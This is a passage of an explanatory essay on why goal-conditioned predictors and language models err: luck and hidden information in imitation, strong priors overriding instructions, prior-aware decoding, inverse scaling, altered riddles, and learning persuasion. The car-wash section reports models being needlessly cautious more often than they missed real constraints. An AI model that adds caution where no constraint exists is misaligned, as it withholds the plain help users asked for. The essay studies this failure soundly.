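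Paster and colleagues fixed this by labelling each run with the average result of a group of runs instead of its own result. They chose the groups so that knowing a run's group gave no information about luck. In the lottery example, all 995 ticket buyers would get the same poor average, including the 45 who won. With these labels, the scores rose to 1.0 on the gamble, 0.99 in Connect Four and 0.81 in 2048. They also proved that ordinary goal-conditioning can reach a goal reliably only if learning that a run reached the goal would not change anyone's predictions of how the environment responded to the actions. The lottery fails this test because learning that a ticket buyer got rich reveals the result of the draw. Common benchmarks such as Atari games have almost no randomness, which the researchers say had hidden the problem. Conversations do involve randomness, since nobody can fully predict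 what the other person will say.

Even without randomness, the data may not include anyone who did well enough to imitate. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a problem with no randomness in which the better first action leads to a better result only in extremely rare runs. The number of runs needed to learn which action is better grows as $10^{H/2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is ten billion runs. Goal-conditioning learns from the results of whole runs, so it generally can't join the good beginning of one run to the good ending of another, as methods that evaluate steps separately can.

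### The three-cards game

Dividing by $p(a)$ corrects for how common an action is, but it can still give the wrong ranking when success requires several good actions in a row. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) show this with a card game in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. In each of three rounds, a player chooses diamonds or hearts. Choosing diamonds all three times always wins, so it is the best strategy. Any sequence that starts with hearts wins half the time, and any sequence that starts with diamonds but includes a heart later always loses.

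Suppose a predictor learns from players who choose at random. Half of them start with diamonds, and a quarter of those go on to play two more. Therefore

$$p(\text{diamonds first, win})=\tfrac12\times\tfrac14=\tfrac18,\qquad p(\text{hearts first, win})=\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$$

$$p(\text{diamonds first}\mid\text{win})=\frac{1/8}{1/8+1/4}=\frac13$$

Two thirds of the winners started with hearts. Dividing by $p(a)$ doesn't change the ratio between the suits, because random players start with each suit equally often. If the rest of the game is random, the chance of winning is lower after diamonds (1/4) than after hearts (1/2).

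An imitator of the winners also copies their later moves rather than playing them at random, and every winner who started with diamonds played diamonds twice more. So if the imitator starts with diamonds, it always wins. But it starts that way only a third of the time, and it wins half of its other games, so its overall chance of winning is $\frac13\times 1+\frac23\times\frac12=\frac23$. If it always started with diamonds, that chance would be 1.

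Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). The probabilities for the first move accurately reflect how the players in the data would finish the game, but not how the agent will. This makes the agent too cautious, because it avoids plans that most of those players would have botched halfway. If the same thing happens in text, a model asked for a solved exercise would tend to choose a plodding method over an elegant one that students seldom complete, even if it could complete the elegant one.

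This happens only because the game involves luck. If hearts paid half a point for certain and the user requested a full point, only three diamonds would meet the request, and the imitator would play perfectly. But hearts sometimes win outright, so the games labeled "won" include both perfect plans and lucky coin tosses.

Suppose we let the imitator play and train a new model on only the games it wins. Starting with diamonds now always leads to a win, and starting with hearts still does half the time, so each round of play and retraining doubles the odds of starting with diamonds.

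| Player | Odds of diamonds to hearts on the first move | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1:1 | 37.5% |
| Imitator of their wins | 1:2 | 67% |
| After one round of retraining | 1:1 | 75% |
| After two | 2:1 | 83% |
| After three | 4:1 | 90% |

The first imitator wins far more often than the random players but starts with diamonds less often. Retraining has to undo this bias against diamonds before it can make the imitator start with them more often than the random players do.

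Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, found a general formula for this process when actions have predictable consequences. Conditioning on success $k$ times in a row amounts to multiplying each complete game's original probability by its chance of winning raised to the power $k$. In the card game, the one winning diamonds sequence keeps a weight of 1, and each of the four hearts sequences gets a weight of $(1/2)^k$. The odds of diamonds to hearts are therefore $1:4/2^k$, matching the values in the table for $k=1$ to $4$.

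They also distinguish coherence from good play. In their example, a racer chooses between a forest path and a ridge. The forest path leads to a reward three quarters of the time. The ridge always leads to a reward if the racer then makes the correct turn, and to a chasm otherwise. Conditioning on the successes of random racers gives the ridge a probability of 40%. If the racer instead accounts for the fact that it will reliably make the correct turn, and chooses each path in proportion to its chance of success, the ridge gets 57% ($1/(1+0.75)$). This policy is coherent because its choices reflect what it will do later, but it still takes the worse path 43% of the time.

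### Treating a guess as knowledge

The division in the lottery example also assumes that an action would work as well for the imitator as it did for the people who took it. This assumption fails if those people knew something the record leaves out. Douglas and colleagues describe a trader who can tell which way a stock is about to move. The trader buys before every rise and sells before every fall, so every trade makes a profit. A predictor that is given only the trades and the profits will correctly learn that buying and selling are equally common and that both are always followed by a profit.

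If we use the predictor to trade, it will buy or sell at random and predict a profit with certainty either way, but it will make a profit only half the time. The expert's purchase is evidence that the stock is about to rise. The model treats its own purchase as the same evidence, even though it chose to buy at random.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analysed this failure, which they call an auto-suggestive delusion. They argue that a model should treat what it observes as evidence and its own actions as interventions, that is, as choices made without the hidden information. Write $\theta$ for the hidden fact, $a$ for the action and $o$ for what happens next. Compare

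$$p(\theta\mid a,o)\propto p(\theta)\,p(a\mid\theta)\,p(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$p(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto p(\theta)\,p(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The first line is correct when an expert chose the action, and the second, where "do" marks an intervention, is correct when the model chose it. They differ only in the factor $p(a\mid\theta)$, which measures how strongly an expert's choice would be evidence for each possible hidden fact.

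A model that treats its own choice as an expert's can even become more confident in an option after it fails. Ortega and colleagues use five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model imitating the expert picks machine 3 and wins nothing. The odds that machine 3 is the best start at 1:4, or 20%. The loss should divide them by three, to 1:12, or about 8%. But if the model counts its own choice as an expert's, it also multiplies the odds by six, which raises them to 1:2, or about 33%.

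They ran this three times with each rule, for twenty rounds each time. When the model counted its choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of those it chose machine 3 nineteen times, won five times and never tried the best machine. When it treated its choices as interventions, it ended up mostly choosing the best machine in all three runs. Three runs per rule are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

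The same reasoning gives another objection to goal-conditioning. Ortega and colleagues point out that a user who types the goal into a prompt is also intervening, and the model wrongly treats the typed goal as evidence about the hidden facts. Writing "this ticket won" at the top of a document doesn't affect the draw, but the predictor will continue as though the ticket had the right numbers.

In a language model, every generated token is an action in this sense. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author usually know who it is, so once the name is in the text, the model assigns a high probability to continuations in which Maxwell is the author. The guess counts as evidence about who wrote the paper, just as the generated code in the bug example counted as evidence about the programmer. Kalai and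 colleagues explain why a base model would guess such things, as it does with birthdays, and the delusion explains why the next paragraph supports the guess.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) found this kind of behaviour in the language models of the time. After a wrong answer, the models usually justified it with false statements, which they identified as false when asked about them separately. In one example, GPT-4 answered "No" and then supported this with a false factorisation, 3 × 3577. The paper suggests that the models were keeping their text consistent with the earlier mistake, since a lack of knowledge alone would not explain these results. This fits the theory, but there is another possible explanation. Human writers also tend to defend what they have just said, and a model could reproduce that habit without drawing any conclusion about the facts.

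How much this matters depends on what else the text contains. If the prompt includes the paper's title page, the author is no longer hidden and the error doesn't arise. According to Ortega and colleagues, the error is small when observations reveal most of the hidden information, but can be large when the observations are ambiguous and the model can't collect more. Hidden causes also matter for current agents that plan by predicting the results of their actions. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a hidden factor can influence both an agent's choice of action and what happens afterwards. A model can then predict recorded events accurately and still be wrong about what an action would cause.

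### Two experiments with small transformers

Douglas and colleagues tested both problems on games. To study delusions, they used a padlock with 15 two-way switches. The first ten positions of its code were always the same, while the last five changed at random from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so they opened every lock within 15 moves. A small transformer (the type of network used in language models) learned to predict their games. It could learn the first ten positions but could only guess the last five. Since the experts' final moves always opened the lock, the network learned to predict success after its own guesses as well.

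The researchers measured the delusion by the divergence between the network's predicted chance that the lock had opened and the true chance. The divergence is zero when the two agree. The network's divergence was 1.386, the same as that from being certain of success when the real chance is one in four ($\ln 4\approx 1.386$). The researchers then had it play, labelled the games in which it didn't find the code as failures, and trained it further on these games. The divergence fell to 0.177.

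However, the network's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. That isn't very surprising, since practice can't reveal a code that changes every game, although it could teach a player to try more combinations. Retraining mostly corrected the network's prediction of success. The experts' games were still valuable, since a network trained only on random play, for the same total number of steps, opened 0.05% of the locks.

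An experiment on predictor-policy incoherence used a transformer with 2.68 million parameters, trained on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. The model was conditioned on winning, played 10,000 games against an opponent that moved at random, and was then trained on those games. This process was repeated. A win scores 1 and a draw 0.5, and the results are averaged over four runs of the experiment.

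| Model | Score going first | Score going second | Measured incoherence (first, second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not conditioned on winning | 0.57 | 0.33 | – |
| Conditioned on winning | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48, 6.06 |
| Conditioned, after one round of retraining | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05, 5.20 |
| Conditioned, after two | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63, 5.68 |

Conditioning and the first round of retraining both clearly improved play, while the second round added very little. Measured incoherence, the divergence between the model's moves with and without the instruction to win, fell after one round and then rose. Douglas and colleagues note that their theory predicts better play at each step but guarantees less incoherence only in the long run. The experiment therefore supports the claim that retraining improves play, but doesn't show that it does so by reducing incoherence.

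### More data or different data

More data of the same kind would not have solved any of these problems. The calculations for the lottery, the card game and the trader all use exact probabilities, as if the predictor had seen unlimited data. With ten million agents instead of a thousand, the predictor would only become more certain that 90% of the successful ones bought lottery tickets. A larger network wouldn't help either, since the predictions were already correct. Ortega and colleagues similarly argue that even a dataset containing every possible sequence of events would not prevent delusions if the experts in it were acting on hidden information.

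If the training data also records what the trader knew, a model can learn to trade only when it has that knowledge. Ortega and colleagues propose having an expert show, at each step the model takes, what the expert would have done, so that the model learns from the expert's choices and not its own. But this requires an expert who is available during training and can see the hidden information. Ortega and colleagues describe learning the same thing from existing recordings alone as an open problem.

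Retraining on the model's own outputs requires real outcomes but not an expert. The padlock network improved its predictions because the researchers checked whether each lock had opened. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's text goes back into its training corpus as ordinary text, without such a check, training on it will only confirm the model's earlier mistakes. Documents that name Maxwell as the author would become more common. Reward training of assistants is closer to the padlock experiment because it scores the model's outputs.

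Douglas and colleagues proved that repeatedly conditioning on success and retraining converges on an optimal policy. The proof assumes a task with a fixed number of steps, a finite number of situations and actions, and a single success or failure at the end. It also assumes that each update is exact and that the original policy gives every action some probability in every situation. The last condition is essential because retraining multiplies existing odds. If no player in the card game had ever started with diamonds, retraining would never have produced one who did. A very small probability is almost as bad in practice. If its odds double each round, an action that starts at one in a billion needs about thirty rounds to become common, and it has to appear in the samples before retraining can reinforce it.

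Karwowski and Douglas later proved that no round of exact retraining lowers the expected return, even when the environment is random. Their version keeps failed runs in the data, so the model learns how the environment behaves in general rather than only in successful runs. They tested the procedure on 140 small random problems with between 4 and 122 situations. Within each problem, return and coherence rose almost together over four rounds, with an average correlation of 0.98.

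These guarantees apply to a single goal. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that learn many goals at once by relabelling. A run that aimed at one goal but reached another becomes an example of how to reach the second. This pools the actions taken for all the goals, so habits from a common goal carry over to a rare one. In a simple navigation task where one goal came up nine times as often as the other, the system learned to reach the common goal efficiently but not the rare one. The paper also proves that repeated retraining can make performance on a goal worse every time.

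Their correction, the same as in the lottery example, is to divide the probability of an action given the goal by its probability in the pooled data, and use the ratio to adjust the previous policy for that goal. On a standard set of tasks, the median improvement was only 3%. It was 149% when they skewed the mix of actions in the data, and 62% when they skewed the mix of goals. Ordinary imitation of successes can thus work well when the data happen to be balanced. Internet text is presumably much less balanced than those tasks, but nobody in this line of work has measured the effect in a full-scale language model.

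Some tasks may not involve a conflict. Karwowski and Douglas cite experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning tends to succeed where the best action for a random player is also the best for an expert. In such tasks, a model that predicts mediocre play later on will still select the right first move. Among the 140 small problems, those where the two rankings disagreed more tended to have more incoherence, though the correlation was modest (0.40).

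## When familiar text overrides the instruction

*Goal-Direction for Simulated Agents*, the forum post with the lottery example, also describes a task with no luck or hidden information, in which the model has to write out the alphabet but skip one letter. GPT-4 correctly skipped the ninth letter about half the time. When the letter to skip was the sixth, OpenAI's earlier model text-davinci-003 gave the correct continuation a probability of only 22%. GPT-2 failed on all 24 letters tested (B to Y).

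The models predictably fail by continuing the ordinary alphabet. When a model reaches the letter it should skip, its context contains one short instruction to skip it, followed by a run of letters that almost always continues with that letter in the training text. Models make the same kind of mistake with lists of numbers. Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, report that GPT-4o, asked in September 2024 for the numbers up to 30 except multiples of 13, left out 13 but included 26.

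### Strong priors

Douglas and colleagues analyse such cases by dividing the prompt into a task description $T$, such as "skip the letter D", and data $X$, such as the letters written so far. The data creates a strong prior if removing the task description barely changes the model's predictions:

$$p(\cdot\mid T,X)\approx p(\cdot\mid X)$$

They measure the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability over all possible next tokens $t$:

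$$\delta=\frac12\sum_t\bigl|\,p(t\mid T,X)-p(t\mid X)\,\bigr|$$

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no tokens in common. A prior counts as strong if the distance is below some small threshold. A strong prior is harmless when the task agrees with the pattern, as in a request for the ordinary alphabet, but becomes a problem when the instruction asks for something else.

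In one example, the prompt lists P, Q, R and S, then a bracketed note to skip the second letter from that point, then T. The note rules out U, so the next letter should be V. The model text-davinci-002 gave the wrong answer, U, a probability of 98%, compared with 99% without the note. When the researchers kept the note but deleted the letters P to S, which don't affect the correct answer, the probability of U fell to 54%.

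On a larger set of altered sequences, the average distance was 0.03 for the smallest version of GPT-2, which gave the correct continuation a probability of 0.4%. For Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, the distance was 0.43 and the probability was 41.2%. So the instruction hardly affected GPT-2's predictions, while it changed Llama's a lot but not enough to make the correct continuation likely.

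### Amplifying the instruction

If an instruction moves the probabilities in the right direction but not far enough, one can try moving them further. To work out how, Douglas and colleagues treat the model's distribution $p_M$ as a product of experts. One expert, $p_C$, takes the whole context into account, and the other, $p_L$, follows the local pattern:

$$p_M\propto p_C^{\,\gamma}\;p_L^{\,1-\gamma}$$

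The weight $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In the mixture of writers, the probabilities are added together, so the model's output may come from either kind of writer. In a product, both experts influence every token, and a token that one of them almost rules out has little chance. Solving for the expert that respects the instruction gives

$$p_C\propto p_M^{\,1+\alpha}\;p_L^{-\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

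Nobody can observe $p_L$ directly, but running the model on the prompt without the task description gives an estimate. Prior-aware decoding therefore runs the model twice at each step. It combines the two sets of logits, the scores that the network computes for each token before turning them into probabilities:

$$L_{\text{new}}=L+\alpha\,(L-L_{\text{without task}})$$

Suppose a model should skip D, has written A, B and C, and can continue only with D or E.

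| | D (wrong) | E (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| With the instruction | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Prior-aware decoding, $\alpha=1$ | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Prior-aware decoding, $\alpha=2$ | 0.03 | 0.97 |

For $\alpha=1$, E gets a weight of $0.3^2/0.05=1.8$ and D gets $0.7^2/0.95\approx 0.52$, so the probability of E is $1.8/2.32\approx 0.78$. The instruction raises the odds of E from 1:19 to 3:7, a factor of about eight. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 applies that factor a second time, and $\alpha=2$ applies it a third time.

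The method resembles dividing by a prior to recover a goal, but it keeps the model's own probability as a factor. That factor helps suppress the junk tokens whose ratios are high only because their probabilities are tiny. A large $\alpha$ weakens this protection because it also amplifies small errors in the logits.

### How well it works

The forum post used a cruder version of the idea, taking the five most likely tokens and picking the one whose logit the instruction raised most. This raised GPT-2's score from 0 to 8 correct letters out of 24. Worked examples in the prompt had raised the score to only one or two, and the model seemed to get those by copying from the examples.

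Douglas and colleagues later tested prior-aware decoding on eleven models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. One task was to write altered sequences. Another, pattern suppression, gave the model a run such as A, B, A, B, A and told it to end with anything but B. In a third, the prompt redefined a word or symbol, for example by swapping the meanings of "lawful" and "unlawful" before asking whether fraud is lawful. The table gives the average probability of a correct answer over the eleven models. (The paper's own row of averages doesn't match its columns, so these come from the individual scores.)

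| Task | Ordinary decoding | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern suppression | 8.0% | 16.2% | 22.7% |
| Redefinition | 57.1% | 69.7% | 73.0% |
| Altered sequences | 20.7% | 29.2% | 37.8% |

With $\alpha=2$, results improved in 30 of the 33 combinations of model and task. Llama 2 13B went from 4.1% to 46.5% on pattern suppression and from 41.2% to 58.8% on altered sequences. In two of the three exceptions, the model had the largest total variation distance of any model measured on that task. The instruction already had a strong effect in those two cases, so there may have been no strong prior to correct.

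Both runs use the same network, so the extra correct answers must come from information that the model already had. The model failed to use it under ordinary sampling, just as Codex failed to write its best code when given buggy prompts. On pattern suppression, prior-aware decoding raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 from 3.2% to 24.8%, while switching to the 13-billion-parameter version without it raised the score only to 4.1%. Subtracting the logits of a smaller model that saw the full prompt brought little gain, which suggests that the benefit comes from isolating the effect of the instruction rather than from comparing a strong predictor with a weak one.

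Even so, the average model still failed at pattern suppression more than three-quarters of the time. The method also needs a prompt that divides neatly into task and data, and access to the model's logits, so someone typing into a chat window can't use it. Its success doesn't prove that a network contains two experts, and Douglas and colleagues leave to future research how well their model matches the network's internal workings.

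### Larger models and familiar text

Researchers had reason to worry that the problem would be worse in larger models. *Inverse Scaling* describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. The contest drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes, and the pattern suppression and redefinition tasks both come from it.

In another winning task, the model had to repeat sentences exactly, including one in which "priors" was misspelled "prios". Small models usually copied the typo, and larger ones corrected it more often. GPT-4 also corrected it in the example the researchers show. A further task asked for a sentence that begins like a famous quotation but ends differently. For both tasks, people agreed with the intended answers in every example checked.

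The proposed explanation is that a model draws on both its training text and the prompt, and that larger models rely more on the training text. If so, the small models' success at copying typos is less impressive, because a model that hasn't learned how "priors" is spelled has no learned spelling to override when the prompt spells it differently.

The term "inverse scaling" comes from Lin, Hilton and Evans, who created TruthfulQA, the test on which a "Professor Smith" prompt produced more truthful answers. They found that larger models could be more likely to repeat common misconceptions. This failure differs from the one in the alphabet task. Even a perfect predictor would usually repeat a common misconception, as in the 70/30 example. But when a document asks for an alphabet without D, the alphabet that follows presumably leaves out D in most cases, so a model that writes D is predicting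 badly.

If these failures are prediction errors, better models should eventually overcome them, and to some extent they did. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the contest's tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with model size on only four of the 11 tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, and on one it rose throughout.

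Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier task that distracts from it. A small model can do neither and guesses, a medium one does the easier task and gets the answer wrong, and a large one can ignore the distraction. They call this explanation speculative and didn't test it. They also warn that a recovery in performance doesn't mean a task is solved, since the largest model often did no better than the smallest. Pattern suppression and redefinition were among the four tasks on which performance kept getting worse as models grew, and on pattern suppression even the best PaLM model scored well below chance. In earlier work, performance on TruthfulQA had also fallen and then recovered.

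One worked example in the prompt improved the largest PaLM model's performance on all four remaining tasks. Also asking for intermediate steps reversed the trend on pattern suppression, so that larger models did better. On redefinition, it added only about six percentage points for the largest model and nothing for the others.

Post-trained models can also do a familiar task instead of the one the prompt asks for. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave people and post-trained models two sentences with a question between them. Questions in this format often ask whether the first sentence implies the second, but some of theirs asked for something else, such as whether the first sentence was positive. People answered the question they were asked. Two models with 11 billion parameters tended to judge implication anyway, as did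 GPT-3.5 to a lesser extent. GPT-4 behaved more like the people, though its results varied a lot from prompt to prompt. People also judged implication when the text between the sentences was irrelevant, such as a remark about soup stock, so falling back on a familiar task is an error only when there is an instruction to follow.

### Improbable answers

McCoy and colleagues argue in *Embers of Autoregression* (2024) that training on next-token prediction should affect a model's performance even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. Decoding a cipher is such a task because it has one correct answer, however improbable that text is. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable sequence of words.

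Their argument is Bayesian, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model has deciphered a word imperfectly, and the evidence favours a rare word over a common one by 10 to 1. If the common word is 100 times as likely in that position, the combined odds favour it by 10 to 1, so the model will probably write it even if the rare word is correct. If the evidence had favoured the common word by 10 to 1, the combined odds would have been 1,000 to 1 in its favour. Weighing the evidence this way reduces the log loss over a whole corpus, because the common word is usually right when the evidence is doubtful, but nearly all the errors fall on the unusual messages.

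A model that deciphered every letter with certainty would have enough evidence to outweigh any prior. So the errors result from limited ability, but the training objective biases them toward familiar text. The alphabet task may work similarly, since a model may be slightly uncertain how the instruction applies at the fourth letter but has a great deal of evidence about what usually follows A, B and C.

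### Reasoning about the wrong problem

Post-training teaches reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought before answering, which might help them notice an unusual instruction. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning did little to lower accuracy on tasks from the contest. Accuracy could still have been low, because the result concerns only the effect of extra reasoning.

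The researchers then wrote trivial questions that looked like famous puzzles. In one, a room of $n$ people has a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and the model has to say how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 often began by comparing the question to the birthday paradox, then applied the kind of solution the real paradox needs. When the researchers controlled how long the models reasoned, both became less accurate with longer reasoning.

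Adding irrelevant mathematical puzzles to these questions tended to make the models more accurate, most clearly OpenAI's o3. Gema and colleagues think the extra material made the famous puzzle harder to recognise. If the errors came from a simple lack of attention, the extra material should have made the models less accurate. A written chain of thought can also reinforce the mistake. Once the model has written that the question is the birthday paradox, that sentence becomes part of the text it continues, as the guess "Maxwell" did in the research paper example.

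Irrelevant details did lower accuracy on counting questions that didn't resemble a famous problem. When Claude Opus 4 was asked how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant probabilities added to the question, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. Longer reasoning can therefore fail to overcome a familiar pattern, and it can also bring in distractions that a quick answer would have avoided.

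### Altered riddles

Tests show that the problem persists in much stronger models. A well-known riddle describes a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays for three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the last word to "Monday", so there was no longer a puzzle to solve, and made similar changes to 29 other riddles. They gave both versions to 100 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

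| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, though the drop was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually recognised that no trick was needed. In 91% of the wrong answers to altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asked for the rest word for word. If a model could recite a riddle, it was more likely to solve it and less likely to solve the altered version. This is close to direct evidence of a strong prior, since the changed word had less effect when the model had memorised the original text better.

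Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that looking for a trick is rational, because text in the form of a riddle nearly always has one. They reply that, rational or not, the models aren't checking whether the question needs a trick. That seems right, but their comparison with people is less fair than it looks, because the study excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle. The remaining participants had no memorised solution to resist. The models also answered without extended reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how well reasoning models would do.

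*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found the same problem with 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, where models gave stock solutions that no longer fitted. The problem is more serious in medical diagnosis. *MedEinst* (2026) altered cases so that subtle evidence contradicted the familiar diagnosis, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave the familiar diagnosis 60.9% of the time. It did better than less capable models on the ordinary cases but made this error more often on the altered ones. Across all the models tested, size had no meaningful correlation with robustness.

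Models also still make errors when a prompt explicitly redefines a symbol. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) tested this with short logic problems in *When Models Ignore Definitions*. In one problem, the model had to read $AB$ as "A or B" (normally written $A+B$) instead of the usual "A and B", and then simplify $AB+A'B$, where $A'$ means "not A". Under the new definition, the expression becomes $A+B+A'+B$, which is always true. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro answered $B$, which is correct under the usual definition. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the new definition here but rejected a redefinition of a standard logic gate. The three models scored between 71% and 86% on problems of this type, but the whole test had only 30 problems, so these scores reflect one or two errors each.

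### The car wash

In February 2026, a question went viral about whether someone who wants a clean car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many assistants recommended walking, which is the usual advice for a short distance. The user's goal requires the car to be there, although this isn't stated in the question.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured the log-odds of "walk" against "drive" in seven open models. They compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that fully took the constraint into account would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, the curves for the two trips had nearly the same shape:

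$$\ln\frac{p(\text{walk}\mid\text{car wash},d)}{p(\text{drive}\mid\text{car wash},d)}\approx\ln\frac{p(\text{walk}\mid\text{coffee},d)}{p(\text{drive}\mid\text{coffee},d)}-k$$

Here $d$ is the distance and $k$ is a roughly constant shift, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. Six of the seven models recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance, but only because its log-odds for walking were already low. They were 0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, so a shift of 2.5 was enough to give the right answer about the car.

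Adding log-odds multiplies the odds, so this resembles a product of experts, though Li and colleagues don't make that comparison or claim to know what happens inside the networks. The need for the car is only one consideration, so a strong enough association between short distances and walking can outweigh it.

A right answer to a trick question is weak evidence of good reasoning, as GPT-OSS-120B shows. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, which changes whether someone can carry the object. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option every time when the constraint was present, but also 18% of the time when it was removed, compared with 10% for human raters. All ten models tested were needlessly cautious more often than they missed a real constraint. On a benchmark made up only of trick questions, that excess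 caution would pass for good reasoning.

The original failure also persisted. In scenarios where an object must be at the destination, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of constraint. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 47% of the time. The ten included reasoning models, one of which, DeepSeek R1, was among the best at telling the paired versions apart.

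Telling four of the models to think step by step barely changed how well they distinguished the two versions. Telling them to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing made DeepSeek R1 much worse, because the model began to apply constraints that weren't there. Worked examples may help more. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models that take both images and text. Sixteen examples in the prompt raised the accuracy of a 235-billion-parameter model by 27.2 points on items that contradict what is normally true, and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The gain on ordinary items suggests that the examples did not merely teach the model to expect a trick, since that should have lowered its accuracy on them. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and seemed to learn mainly the answer format.

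## Asking a predictor for persuasive text

Anyone can read an alphabet to check that it leaves out D, but a persuasive letter succeeds only if it changes a reader's mind, and the same letter may work on one person and fail on another. Log loss doesn't measure whether text persuades its readers, so even a perfect predictor may not have learned how to write a letter that does.

*Large Content And Behavior Models* (Khandelwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) describes this gap using three levels of communication that Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver distinguished in 1949: whether the symbols arrive accurately, whether they convey the intended meaning, and whether the message makes the receiver act as the sender wants. Ordinary training text contains little information about the third level. For example, some developers train models on 600,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which show how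 people write emails but not whether the recipients opened them or how long they spent reading. Developers also tend to remove the numbers of likes and shares from forum pages before training.

### What the word "persuasive" selects

A prompt that asks for a persuasive letter raises the probability of text that tends to appear with that description. For a text $t$,

$$p(t\mid\text{"persuasive"})\propto p(t)\,p(\text{"persuasive"}\mid t)$$

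When a prompt asks for persuasive text, how likely a predictor is to produce a particular kind of text depends on how common such text is and how often people describe it as persuasive. Its effect on readers matters only if it influences that description. People may call a letter persuasive because it changed their minds, but also because it sounds forceful, has a famous author or answers an assignment to write something persuasive.

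Suppose half of all letters are stirring and half are factual, and people use the word mostly for the stirring ones.

| | Stirring letters | Factual letters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all letters | 50% | 50% |
| How often people call them persuasive | 50% | 10% |
| Share of the letters called persuasive | 83% | 17% |
| Average change in a reader's opinion | 6 points | 10 points |

When a perfect predictor is asked for a persuasive letter, the letters it writes move readers by 6.7 points on average, compared with 8 points when the prompt asks only for a letter. If the two labelling rates were swapped, asking for a persuasive letter would raise the average to 9.3 points, so whether the word "persuasive" helps depends on how people use it.

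The most effective kind of letter may also be rare. If only one letter in 100,000 moves readers by 20 points, and everyone calls such letters persuasive, the predictor will still write one only about once in 30,000 attempts.

### Records of changed minds

Some training text records effects on readers. On the forum Change My View, people post an opinion and mark the replies that change it. *Change My View?* (2026) recounts an early finding that successful replies tended to match the language and style of the person they were answering. In *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025), language models rated arguments from the forum on qualities such as interest, and these ratings helped predict which arguments succeeded. If the marks stay in the training text, a model can lower its loss by learning which replies tend to earn them. Reviews, sales reports and accounts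 of debates presumably contain similar evidence, so a good predictor could learn a lot about persuasion.

General models seem to have learned only a little of this by 2024. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) asked models which of two tweets would get more engagement, where guessing is right half the time. GPT-4o was right 57% of the time, or 62% with ten worked examples. A much smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, reached 78% after training on data that included people's reactions. The information was therefore learnable, but ordinary training had not taught GPT-4o much of it. (Engagement is an imperfect substitute for persuasion, since many of the people who like a tweet already agree with it.)

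Khandelwal and colleagues propose adding people's reactions to the training text, so that a video's transcript includes its number of views and how often people replayed each scene. The model then has to predict the effect of a message as well as the message itself. A user could ask for a message with a high score, but this is goal-conditioning and has the same weakness as in the lottery example. A celebrity's posts get many likes whatever they say, so a model asked for a popular post may imitate a celebrity.

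### Persuasive style

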